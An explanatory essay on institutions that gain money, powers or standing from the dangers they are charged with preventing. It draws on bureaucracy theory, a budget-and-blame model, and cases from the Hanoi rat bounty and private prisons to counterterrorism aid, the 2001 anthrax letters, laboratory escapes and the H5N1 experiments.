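# Institutions that benefit from the dangers they are charged with preventing

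## What it means to benefit from a danger one is charged with preventing

Some institutions that exist to reduce a danger gain money, powers or standing when that danger grows or persists. In the autumn of 2001, letters carrying anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The Department of Justice concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist whose failing vaccine programme revived after the attacks. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011).

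If the Department is right, the letters were an extreme case, in which one man committed a crime. Usually there is no crime, only an institution that has both a mandate, the task given to it by a law, charter or contract, and a perverse incentive, a reward for worsening or not solving the problem it is supposed to reduce. A vaccine programme that gains support after an attack has such an incentive no matter who sent the letters, even if nobody on its staff ever acts on it.

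These incentives often come from a dual mandate, which requires one body to promote or carry out an activity and also make it safe. But a body with a single protective task can have them too. A counterterrorism agency that does nothing except fight terrorism may still need terrorism to justify its size. Regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they ought to restrain, is a separate problem because it benefits those firms rather than the protector.

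### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who accuse an institution of living off the danger it is supposed to prevent usually claim that it gains when the danger grows, that this gain changes what it does, and that the change leaves the public worse off.

The authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rats in order to rid the city of them. More rats meant more income for the people collecting the bounty, and health inspectors discovered people in the suburbs raising rats for the money. Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle* quotes the historian Vann's account, according to which the scheme ended up increasing the rodent population.

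Few institutions offer such a complete case. A town with many fires will probably have a large fire brigade, but this shows only that the town buys the protection it needs. A change in an institution's behaviour doesn't prove harm either. An agency that lobbies harder after an attack is responding to an incentive, but if its budget was too small before the attack, the lobbying may benefit the public.

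### Four channels

The simplest way an institution can benefit from a danger is through income. A government agency's appropriation, a security firm's sales and a charity's donations may all rise when people are more afraid. Powers and prestige can grow in the same way, and some officials value them more than money.

A second way to benefit from a hazard is to hold or make it. Researchers developing a vaccine against a pathogen generally need the pathogen itself, and some do gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier spread between mammals. The counterpart in artificial intelligence is dangerous-capability research, which elicits, measures or creates harmful abilities or behaviour in AI models to prepare for them. In both fields the protective work can itself become a source of danger, and the careers, equipment and permits that come with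 the work depend on it continuing.

An institution can also leave a weakness open. An intelligence agency that discovers a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, can report it so that the maker fixes it for everyone. Or it can stay silent and write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Although the agency did not create the flaw, its silence leaves the public at risk.

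The last channel is control of the evidence about the threat. Those who know most about a danger often have budgets that depend on it, which gives them an opening for threat inflation, or describing a danger as greater than the evidence available at the time supports. *What's the damage* (Voss and Lingens) models a related problem in environmental policy, where a government relies on officials with their own political motives to tell it how much damage an industry does. The official has more influence when the damage is more uncertain. The government's best contract rewards an official who is greener than the government for truthfully reporting that the damage is low, which is the report that the official would least like to make.

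One institution may use several of these channels. For example, an intelligence agency can keep software flaws secret and also brief legislators on how serious the threat of hacking is.

### Where the idea comes from

The economic version comes from William Niskanen, who had worked as an analyst in and around the US defence establishment. His 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* defined a bureau as a nonprofit organisation funded mainly by a sponsor's appropriation or grant, in which nobody may legally keep the difference between revenue and cost (quoted in Sandler's review of *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*). Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, had already proposed that the head of a bureau, having no profit to pursue, seeks the largest possible budget, because salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. He thought the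 assumption would work even for officials who care little about money and a great deal about the public interest, because a larger budget also gives them more ability to change things.

From this he derived a formal model in which bureaus supply more than the public would choose to buy at cost. He also expected officials to spend a significant part of their time on promotion, for instance by claiming that a public "need" or a military "requirement" must be met at any price. He argued that the public's interest in keeping a bureau would fade, and that the main interest in continuing it "(or a war)" would probably come from the bureau and its suppliers.

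On Niskanen's account, a budget-maximising bureau that produces protection would produce too much of it, which is wasteful but does not increase the danger. The account implies a perverse incentive only once we add that danger, or the sponsor's belief in danger, raises the demand for protection.

Scholars also dispute what officials want. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, objects that officials care about the surplus they control, not the total budget. Niskanen had moved toward this view by 1975, according to Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*. In his revised model, officials value the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of doing the job, which they take as perquisites, including an easier life as a manager. In a protective institution, such an official would gain most from a danger that looks large but requires little work, and nothing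 from one that brings more money but just as much more work. Sandler notes that the 1971 book contained no empirical evidence, and Weimer describes the later tests of the model as mixed.

Charles Tilly, a sociologist and historian of European states, compared governments to protection rackets in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985). He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and sells protection against it. A legitimate protector provides protection that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears. Governments fall somewhere between the two. Tilly counts a government as running a protection racket to the extent that the threats it guards against are imaginary or result from its own activities.

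Tilly also drew on the economic historian Frederic Lane, who asked who keeps the difference between what protection costs and what people pay for it. A prince who can hold off his enemies for 50 million pounds and collects 75 million in taxes keeps 25 million as tribute. Citizens who owned their government would push down both the cost and the tribute, whereas managers who owned it would keep costs high by paying themselves well. So institutions with the same protective task can behave quite differently depending on who controls them. Tilly admitted that his essay brought "no evidence worthy of the name", but it remains useful for distinguishing protectors who control the danger from those who do not.

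The best-known version of this idea comes from Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet. He told the South by Southwest conference in Austin in March 2010 that "institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." According to Barry Popik's *Institutions will try to preserve the problem*, Jay Rosen, who taught at the same university as Shirky, posted the sentence on Twitter on 14 March with the comment that it applied to the press, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly named it the Shirky Principle within weeks. Kelly changed the meaning slightly. Shirky said that institutions "try" to preserve the problem, whereas Kelly wrote in The Technium's *The Shirky Principle* that complex solutions such as companies or industries become so dedicated to a problem that they often "inadvertently perpetuate" it. His example is the trade union, which arose to protect workers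 from management and now, he argues, gives companies a reason to keep the management they have. He offers no data for this, and the principle is better read as a hypothesis than as an established regularity.

### How the effect can arise without bad intent

Kelly's "inadvertently" needs a mechanism, and there are at least three candidates.

People who think a danger is grave are more likely to apply for work on it. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2007) studied officials who work hard because they care about the job. He concluded that some bureaus do better with staff who favour their clients more than the government does, and others with staff who are harder on them. But the people who apply need not have the bias that the job requires. A 2004 draft of the paper predicted that selection would be "bifurcated", with bureaus attracting both the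 best-suited and the worst-suited. According to Weimer, Niskanen himself came to accept that some officials are zealots for what their bureau produces, and said he had been a zealot for efficiency. Zealots are sincere when they ask for larger budgets, and they may be right to ask, but alarm from a staff who already believed the danger was grave is weaker evidence of it.

Another is survival. Suppose that a government starts ten programmes against ten dangers, and closes each one when its danger seems to have passed. After twenty years, without anyone having planned it, the programmes still running will be those whose dangers persisted and those whose managers were good at making their dangers seem to persist. According to a tribute to Niskanen published by the Cato Institute, an agency, once it exists, constantly advocates for its own budget and meets almost no organised opposition, since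 the taxpayers who might oppose it are scattered. This selection can also mislead critics. Agencies that solved their problems and closed are no longer there to count, so the ones that remain would look like proof of Shirky's remark even if none of them had preserved the problem it was meant to solve.

A job can also shape what people believe. Techdirt's article on Kelly's post, *Institutions Will Seek To Preserve The Problem*, linked it to Upton Sinclair's line that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Debating competitions provide better evidence. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) examines international tournaments that randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion. The debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and grew more confident in it.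 Neither an hour of exchanging arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect. Because sides were assigned at random, prior conviction cannot explain the result. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, though, and might differ over a career. Years in one role might strengthen them, or contact with the facts might weaken them.

### Blame as a counterweight

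But institutions also get blamed when the danger strikes. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians pass the blame on to bureaucrats. Moynihan and Nielsen found that elected officials who were given performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*.

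The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows how strong this pressure can be. After Hurricane Andrew devastated South Florida in 1992, Congress told FEMA to improve greatly or be abolished, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. FEMA recovered, and in 1997 President Clinton called it one of the most popular agencies in government. Roberts (2004) attributes the recovery to a reputation for anticipating what politicians and the public needed and supplying it efficiently. For those years, at least, FEMA gained standing by doing its job well.

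By 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, FEMA was in disgrace again, and this time the federal role grew. *How Hurricane Katrina made the feds more powerful* (Kettl, 2015) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that put the federal share of damage costs from major hurricanes at about 26 percent on average from 1989 to 2004 and 69 percent since Katrina. These figures cover the whole federal government, not FEMA's own budget, but they show that a conspicuous failure can be followed by a larger role for the level of government that failed.

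Blame also tends to come after the harm. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Later work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, disputes how short-sighted voters are and suggests that legislators underrate public support for preparation. If so, part of the weakness comes from politicians' beliefs about voters, which should be easier to correct than short-sighted voting.

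Fear of blame deters some ways of benefiting from a danger more than others. It gives an agency good reason to keep its pathogens secure. But it can make threat inflation worse, because an official who warns of an attack that never comes usually suffers little for it, while one who fails to warn of a real attack may be ruined.

### Testing a case

Each of the three claims can be tested. If an institution gains from a danger, its budget, sales or legal powers should increase after the danger grows. They should also decrease after it shrinks, which is the more telling test. The accusation is much weaker if the institution's funding is fixed in advance or grows with proven success.

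Showing that the gain changes an institution's conduct requires a comparable institution that does not gain. Niskanen proposed comparing a bureau with a private firm that supplies the same thing. For a sole producer such as the Department of Defense, he suggested comparing the bureau with itself at different times, or with a similar bureau in another jurisdiction. He admitted that such tests would be difficult. Hiring makes them harder still, since a difference in behavior between two agencies may come from the people they attract rather than the rewards they face.

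Whether the public is worse off depends on what the institution prevented. Prevented harm is hard to see, but researchers can sometimes estimate it. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness avoids about $15 of future damage. A laboratory could gain from public fear of anthrax, use that fear to lobby, and still produce a vaccine that saves far more people than its own stocks endanger. Another laboratory could gain very little and still not be worth the risk if one accident there could start an epidemic.

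## Income that rises with the danger

When a danger grows, the agency that guards against it may receive more money, but it is also more likely to be blamed. It benefits overall only if the extra money outweighs the added risk of blame.

### A model of budget and blame

Let D stand for the size of the danger, such as the number of active terrorist groups. The agency has a basic budget B that does not depend on the danger, and it receives an additional amount k for every unit of D. A disaster happens in a given year with probability p(D), which rises with D. If a disaster happens, the agency suffers blame, which costs it L in lost funding, dismissals and reputation, all converted into money. Its expected payoff for the year is

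B + kD − p(D)L

If the danger grows by one unit, the agency gains k, while its expected blame grows by L times the rise in p. The agency therefore benefits from more danger whenever k exceeds that added blame. The basic budget B makes no difference, because the agency receives it in any case.

Suppose each unit of danger brings the agency $2 million and raises the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would harm the agency as much as losing $150 million. One more unit then adds $1.5 million of expected blame, leaving the agency with a net gain of $500,000. The public may be far worse off, since L includes only the agency's own losses and not the deaths and damage. The agency would instead lose from added danger if blame were heavy enough, or if the legislature fixed the budget in advance, so that k was zero.

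| Case | Extra income per unit of danger | Extra expected blame | Effect on the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget follows danger, blame of $150 million | $2 million | $1.5 million | Gains $0.5 million |
| Budget follows danger, blame of $300 million | $2 million | $3 million | Loses $1 million |
| Fixed budget, blame of $150 million | None | $1.5 million | Loses $1.5 million |

The chance of a disaster need not rise at a steady rate. Suppose that D runs from 0 to 100 and p(D) is D²/10,000, so that each added unit of danger raises the chance by more than the one before. With k at $2 million and L at $150 million, the agency does best when D is about 67. Doubling L lowers the best level to about 33. Such an agency would fight hard against a severe danger and lose interest once the danger became moderate, so we can infer little from its effort in a crisis about whether it wants to eliminate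 the danger.

The model overstates the agency's incentive to let the danger grow in one respect, because it ignores the effort and legal risk of making a danger worse, although neglecting one can be easy. It may also understate the incentive, because it treats every disaster as a loss for the agency, whereas the federal role in disaster relief grew after Hurricane Katrina. If officials care about surplus rather than total budget, as Niskanen came to think, k should include only the money left over after paying for the extra work.

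### Rat tails in Hanoi

The rat catchers of colonial Hanoi had a large k and almost no L. The French authorities feared that rats in the new sewers would spread plague, but the sewer workers refused to hunt them, so in 1902 the authorities offered a bounty of a few cents per rat. Officials accepted tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, the historian Michael Vann explained in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). But a tail doesn't prove that a rat is dead, and people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

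Vann, who first published on the episode in 2003, came across it by chance in a French archive. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, he told Franceschini that the file held about a hundred identical forms with daily totals from April to July 1902. The totals began at a few hundred, often reached between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day passed 20,000 before falling to zero. The file didn't explain the numbers, and Vann spent years working out the story from other archives, memoirs and medical records. After about three months, he told Gilbert, the French noticed live rats without tails, which led them to the rat farms. They also discovered that smugglers were bringing in rats from across northern Vietnam.

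This is good evidence that the payment changed behaviour, since it is hard to think of another reason to farm rats and cut off their tails. It is much weaker evidence that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats. The forms record the number of tails, but not how many came from farms. Without a count of living rats or a similar city that paid no bounty, nobody can say how the population changed.

The catchers also had little in common with a public safety agency. They had no mandate, no budget to defend and no superior who would dismiss them if plague broke out. They could breed rats cheaply at home, while few agencies can so cheaply produce the hazard they are meant to prevent. The health officials who ran the scheme were more like such an agency, and they had no reason to want more rats.

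### Prisons that earn money by the day

Private prisons in the United States usually receive a fixed fee per day for each occupied bed. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) models an operator that receives a fee P and spends C per inmate per day. The operator can delay an inmate's release by d days beyond the date the state prefers, but the effort costs it Md². Its profit from the delay is (P − C)d − Md², which is highest when d equals (P − C)/(2M). If the margin is $10 a day and M is 5 cents, the most profitable delay is 100 days. If M doubles, the delay falls to 50 days.

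To test the idea, Mukherjee used records from Mississippi, which began using private prisons in 1996. Directly comparing inmates in private and public prisons would mislead, because the state sent men with longer sentences to private prisons. But private beds were cheaper, and the state filled them first, usually within two weeks of a prison's opening. An inmate's chance of going to a private prison therefore depended partly on how many private beds happened to open or close during his sentence. Mukherjee used these changes in the number of beds as an instrument, meaning something that affects where a man serves his time but should not otherwise affect how long he serves. Her sample covered 26,593 prison terms that began between 1996 and 2004, all served by men with sentences of one to six years. About a fifth of these terms included time in a private prison.

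She found that men in private prisons served about 90 extra days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 141 days. By her other measure, they served an extra 4.8 percent of their sentences. The extra days cost almost half of what the state expected to save by hiring private operators.

A parole board of five state employees decided when to release inmates, and it used the same procedure for private and public prisons. However, the board considered violations of prison rules, which prison staff recorded, so a private operator could influence its decisions. In private prisons, 46 percent of inmates received at least one violation, compared with 18 percent in public prisons. After adjusting for differences between inmates, Mukherjee still found a gap of 9 to 14 percentage points.

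The 90 days are well established, but it is less clear that profit was the motive. The records of violations start in 2000, after most of the new beds had opened, so Mukherjee couldn't use her instrument to test this part of the explanation. Guards earned $35,000 a year in private prisons and $50,000 in public ones, and inmates complained of too few guards and poor conditions, all of which might have led to more real misconduct. Private staff may also have recorded more of what happened.

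Mukherjee's study is also limited because it compares private prisons with public ones, not daily fees with another form of payment. In 2001 two of the private prisons received a guarantee of payment for 90 percent of their beds. This could have tested the effect of daily fees, but the prisons were already more than 90 percent full, so the guarantee had no effect. Because they were so full, the state might have quickly refilled any empty bed, in which case keeping an inmate longer would have brought the operator little extra income. She also points out that public prisons' budgets depend on inmate numbers, so her comparison group had a similar incentive.

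Of the three cases, this contract is the closest to the funding of an ordinary public service. But holding a man longer prolongs the service without making the public less safe. The danger would worsen if the men released were more likely to commit new crimes, but Mukherjee found no clear effect on reoffending. Her estimate was compatible with anything from a fall of 5.7 percentage points to a rise of 9.1.

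Prison companies might also try to increase the supply of inmates. Mukherjee mentions a company that paid two judges more than $2.6 million to lengthen sentences and send young offenders to its facility. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *Do Private Prisons Affect Criminal Sentencing?*, looked for a more general effect by comparing sentences from courts on either side of state borders, before and after prisons opened. They reported a large, short-lived increase in sentences after private prisons opened and none after public ones did. In the published version, Dippel and Poyker (2023) described the effect as small and confined to the first two months. They thought the new prison had probably just been on judges' minds, and that direct influence by the companies did not fit the evidence. So the incentive seems to have had more effect inside the prisons, where the operators wrote the records, than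 in the courts.

### Military aid to states that host militants

A government that receives foreign money to fight militants on its territory is closer to the model, since the danger brings in the income. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent*, argued that such a government has little reason to defeat the militants quickly if the aid will end once they are gone. In Bapat's model, the United States keeps paying because the aid discourages the host government from making a deal with the militants, which keeps them out of power even if it does not disarm them. In his data from 1997 to 2006, US military aid was associated with 59 percent longer survival for militant groups in the recipient country.

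Separate evidence indicates that the income follows the danger. Boutton and Carter (2014), in *Fair-Weather Allies?*, found that the link between terrorism and US aid depends strongly on whether the terrorism threatens the United States directly. In *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015), Boutton applies this to Yemen, where President Saleh lost US aid in 2005 and probably concluded that without al-Qaeda his country would get little attention. After failed attacks on US airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official called the plots "a blessing for us". Boutton reads a series of prison escapes and Saleh's amnesty deals with al-Qaeda leaders partly as ways to obtain more aid. That interpretation is plausible, but bad prison management could also explain the escapes.

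The statistical case is harder to judge. Militants who are difficult to defeat probably attract more aid, which would produce Bapat's correlation even if every recipient did its best to defeat them. He tried to correct for this by using the host country's population and type of government as instruments, but later work found that both affect the survival of militant groups in other ways. A replication covering 1990 to 2013 used the donor's total government spending instead, and added aid from Britain, France and Germany. It found that average aid from each of the four donors lengthened a group's expected life, by between 30 and 128 percent depending on the donor and the baseline. But a donor's total spending is the same for all its recipients in any one year, so the instrument captures only differences between years, and anything else that changed over the period might explain the result.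 Only 69 of the 487 groups in the US analysis collapsed, which also leaves few cases to learn from.

Boutton (2014), in *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation*, found that US aid helped to reduce terrorism in states without a foreign rival but increased it in states with one. Boutton (2019), in *Of terrorism and revenue*, makes a similar argument about personalist regimes, in which a single ruler pays supporters to stay loyal. For governments like these, the money is worth more than peace with the militants. By contrast, Indonesia received US help after the Bali bombing of 2002 and, in Boutton's account, almost eliminated the international terrorist threat from its territory. He notes that Kenya's president also has a reason to want stability, because terrorism scares away tourists and makes him less popular. Such leaders have a high L in the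 model.

Even where aid makes the danger worse, the recipient may not be prolonging it on purpose. *Paying Them to Hate US* reports that doubling US military aid raises the risk of anti-American terrorism by 4.4 percentage points, but attributes this to corruption and exclusion, which lead people who lose out at home to blame the United States for supporting their government. Brekhov offers a different explanation in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), where aid works as a kind of insurance for the recipient's income. If the two countries want different things, even an efficient agreement between them will let the recipient divert some of the money, so poor results would be part of what the donor agreed to pay for.

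A host government also answers to different people than a domestic safety agency does. When militants in Yemen attack Americans, Yemeni officials bear only part of the blame. An agency whose own citizens die will usually face a higher L, so the same funding rule would probably have a smaller effect at home than the findings on aid suggest.

### Two campaigns that finished

Some institutions have ended the problem they existed to solve. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which it hoped to finish in ten years. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated.

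It helped that people could check whether the smallpox campaign had finished. Smallpox has no animal host and causes a visible rash, and international commissions required two years of searching without a case before they certified a country. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 for a report of a confirmed case. There was almost no chance of anyone producing cases to collect this bounty, as Hanoi's villagers had farmed rats to collect theirs, because the virus was no longer circulating and investigators would trace any new case to its source.

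Success also did not threaten the staff's careers. Many were on loan from national health services and could return to them, and the campaign's director, D. A. Henderson, left in 1977 to become dean of a school of public health. The governments that paid for the campaign also gained when it ended, because they could stop routine vaccination.

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, is hard to reconcile with the view that income determines behaviour. Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and its income came from people who feared the disease. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025), annual door-to-door collections by mothers had raised $250 million since 1950. Yet by the March of Dimes' own account, the foundation spent 17 years funding research towards a vaccine. It then paid for the trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine, which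 researchers tested on more than 1.8 million children, according to National Geographic (2015). The government licensed the vaccine in April 1955, on the day the results came out.

The foundation's success against polio left it with a large network of volunteers and a shrinking problem. The sociologist David Sills studied those volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. The e-Volunteerism article *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* discusses the question the foundation faced, namely what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once the job is done. In 1958 the foundation took up birth defects, using the volunteers and fundraising methods it had built up against polio.

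The earlier example shows how much a new mission can affect an agency's incentive to eliminate a danger. The agency faces 50 units of danger, each of which brings in $2 million a year and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost it $150 million. If it eliminates the danger, it loses $100 million of income and avoids $75 million of expected blame, leaving it $25 million a year worse off. It breaks even if it can carry a quarter of the lost income over to other work, and gains if it can carry over more. Credit for the achievement would also increase its incentive to eliminate the danger.

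The foundation did not preserve polio to survive, but it then took on birth defects, a problem it probably could not solve. Polio was one disease with one kind of cause, whereas birth defects are many disorders with many causes, and no single vaccine could end them.

Two successes are too few to tell which of their features mattered most. Both campaigns eventually had an effective vaccine, and without one neither a clear end point nor good prospects for the staff would have been enough. But a counterterrorism agency lacks most of what helped these campaigns. No commission can certify that the last terrorist has gone, and officers who have spent twenty years on one enemy may find it hard to use that knowledge elsewhere. The agency can more easily find a new mission, but in security work that is often another threat.

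## Holding dangerous pathogens in order to defend against them

Institutions that work on biodefence, meaning protection against biological attacks and the most dangerous natural outbreaks, hold the pathogens they guard against. Anyone testing an anthrax vaccine, for example, must eventually expose vaccinated animals to live spores to see whether they survive. Staff can steal a pathogen, a broken pipe can release it, and gain-of-function research can make it more dangerous.

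Biodefence can cause harm without any perverse incentive. A laboratory whose staff want a disease to disappear can still have a leaking drain. So when harm occurs, we need to ask whether someone had a reason to let the danger grow, or whether the harm came simply from having the pathogen in the building.

### The anthrax letters

In biodefence, the case against Bruce Ivins comes closest to an example of harm caused by an incentive. He worked at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to the Department of Justice, the company that made the existing anthrax vaccine could not get it to the required potency in the summer of 2001. By early September the institute was down to its last approved lot, and without up-to-date vaccinations Ivins could not enter the rooms where he handled live anthrax. Critics were blaming the vaccine for the illnesses of Gulf War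 veterans. Managers were also considering moving him to work on glanders, another bacterial disease, and one of them recalled that he replied, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do."

The Food and Drug Administration approved the vaccine within a few months of the letters, although according to the Department it still did not meet the original standard. Ivins's career recovered, and he received an award for his work on anthrax.

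His former superiors dispute the motive. ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*, a joint investigation with Frontline and McClatchy, reports that Ivins had little to do with the troubled vaccine and was mainly developing its replacement. Gerard Andrews, who headed his division, said the Pentagon had already approved a full year's funding for the new vaccine and planned to invest well over $15 million in it over five years. Ivins shared the patent rights and could have earned up to $150,000 a year if the vaccine had reached the market. He received at least $6,000 in royalties, and his lawyer said prosecutors had privately dismissed money as a motive.

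The scientific evidence concerned a flask of spores called RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and kept. The National Research Council committee agreed with the FBI that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax and that their spores shared several genetic features with those in the flask, according to the National Academies. But it found that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The flask was not the immediate source, since someone must have grown at least one new batch from it. The committee made no finding on Ivins's guilt. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist who worked on the FBI's case, said she would have voted to acquit him, while the lead prosecutor remained confident that a jury would have convicted him. A later official review supported the committee's doubts, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax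 Investigation*.

It therefore remains unproved that a threat to a vaccine programme led anyone to kill. The evidence that the anthrax came from a culture kept for research is much stronger. Scientists isolated the Ames strain in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the Army institute, and the Department of Justice says that nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. By 2001 research laboratories around the world were using the strain. Whoever sent the letters probably used anthrax that scientists had kept and shared for defensive work, whether or not the sender cared about vaccine funding.

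### More money and more laboratories

Congress responded to the letters by raising federal funding for civilian biodefence from well under $1 billion in fiscal 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, according to budget analysts at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's biosecurity centre. In 2004 Project BioShield set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs. VaxGen won an $877.5 million contract to make the new anthrax vaccine, but the government cancelled it when the company could not produce the doses in time, ProPublica reports.

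The number of laboratories grew as well. Biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, is for pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of level 3 laboratories registered to handle the most tightly controlled pathogens rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that 10,639 American workers had approved access to these pathogens by 2010. A count from before the 2001 anthrax letters would make a better baseline, but no federal agency tracked the total number of laboratories.

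Each additional worker can contribute to the defence but could also misuse a pathogen, so for any given rate of misuse, the total risk rises with the number of workers. If the chance of any one worker misusing a pathogen in a given year were one in a million, the chance that at least one of 10,639 workers would do so would be about 1 percent a year, or 10 percent over a decade. Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be far lower, especially since the government began to screen workers more strictly after 2001.

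Spending clearly rose with the danger, but it is harder to say whether it would fall if the danger did. By 2014, after more than a decade without another deadly anthrax attack, the President was still requesting about $6.7 billion for civilian biodefence. Analysts who tracked the budget found that 88 percent of the request was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as preparing for natural epidemics. The continued spending might mean that the programmes could outlast the threat that produced them, but their wider uses are also a good reason to keep funding them.

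### Accidents

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle, pigs and sheep, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. A site there housed a public institute that diagnosed the disease and a private company, Merial, that made vaccines against it. The farms were infected with a strain that both of them used and that had long since stopped circulating in nature. Investigators concluded that contaminated wastewater had probably leaked from old, damaged drains, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated soil off the site.

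The institute, the company and the agriculture ministry had known for years that the drains at Pirbright were old, but had not settled who should pay to replace them. Each could save money by waiting for another to act. This gave them an incentive to neglect safety, but none of them stood to gain from an outbreak, and the same incentive would exist at any site with shared drains.

The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah grew anthrax, used radiation to kill the spores, and sent them to laboratories that were developing detectors and diagnostic tests. In May 2015 a company in Maryland discovered that some of the supposedly dead spores it had received could still grow. A Pentagon review that July found that Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories over more than a decade. The radiation had not killed all the spores, and the tests meant to detect survivors had missed them. Nobody is known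 to have fallen ill. Dugway shipped the spores only because so many laboratories were working on defences against anthrax, and it gained nothing from the mistake.

The most serious accident in this category, if it was one, happened in 1977, when an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Viruses of that type had disappeared from the human population two decades earlier. The new virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. If it had been circulating since then, it would have accumulated many mutations, so it had probably been kept in a freezer. It mostly infected people under about 25, who were too young to have been exposed to the earlier strains.

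Either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that used live virus could explain the virus's return. An outbreak of swine flu at an American army base in 1976 had renewed interest in H1N1 vaccines. The virologist Peter Palese later wrote that a leading Chinese colleague had told him of trials on several thousand military recruits. Rozo and Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and thought a vaccine trial more likely than a laboratory accident, which would mean that the pandemic resulted from an attempt to protect people from one. A few people have suggested that the virus survived in natural ice or that someone released it on purpose, but little evidence supports either idea.

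In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a defence of his own research, Fouchier objects that laboratories in 1977 had limited containment and that researchers were testing both weakened and wild strains on people. He is right that the episode cannot be used to estimate how often a modern high-containment laboratory leaks, but it still matters as a possible example of protective work causing worldwide harm.

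### How often pathogens escape

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found reports of 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69 percent of the infections. Half of the infections involved a single type of salmonella, mostly from an outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories, so the total is weak evidence about biodefence.

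By far the largest of the 16 escapes on the list was at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where workers used expired disinfectant and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease usually found in livestock. The virus that causes SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape led to 11 cases. Only three of the 16 escapes came from laboratories with an obvious military or counterterrorism role: Dugway, a bioterrorism laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the military institute in Taiwan. Those three escapes led to one known infection in total.

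Judging by these reports, ordinary vaccine production and public health research have caused more illness than preparation for biological attacks. But military laboratories may be less likely to publish their accidents, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that every earlier list was incomplete, partly because laboratories report on themselves. The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), covers three more years and reports 712 infections.

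### Making bird flu spread through the air

Those accidents involved existing pathogens, but in 2011 two teams made new ones using the bird flu virus H5N1. H5N1 had killed nearly 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread between them through the air. Virologists use ferrets because influenza affects them much as it affects people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined genes from H5N1 and an H1N1 virus. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both teams received money under a grant from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID).

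Fouchier told a conference that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. A US advisory board asked for key details to be removed from both papers. In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The journals published both papers in full in 2012.

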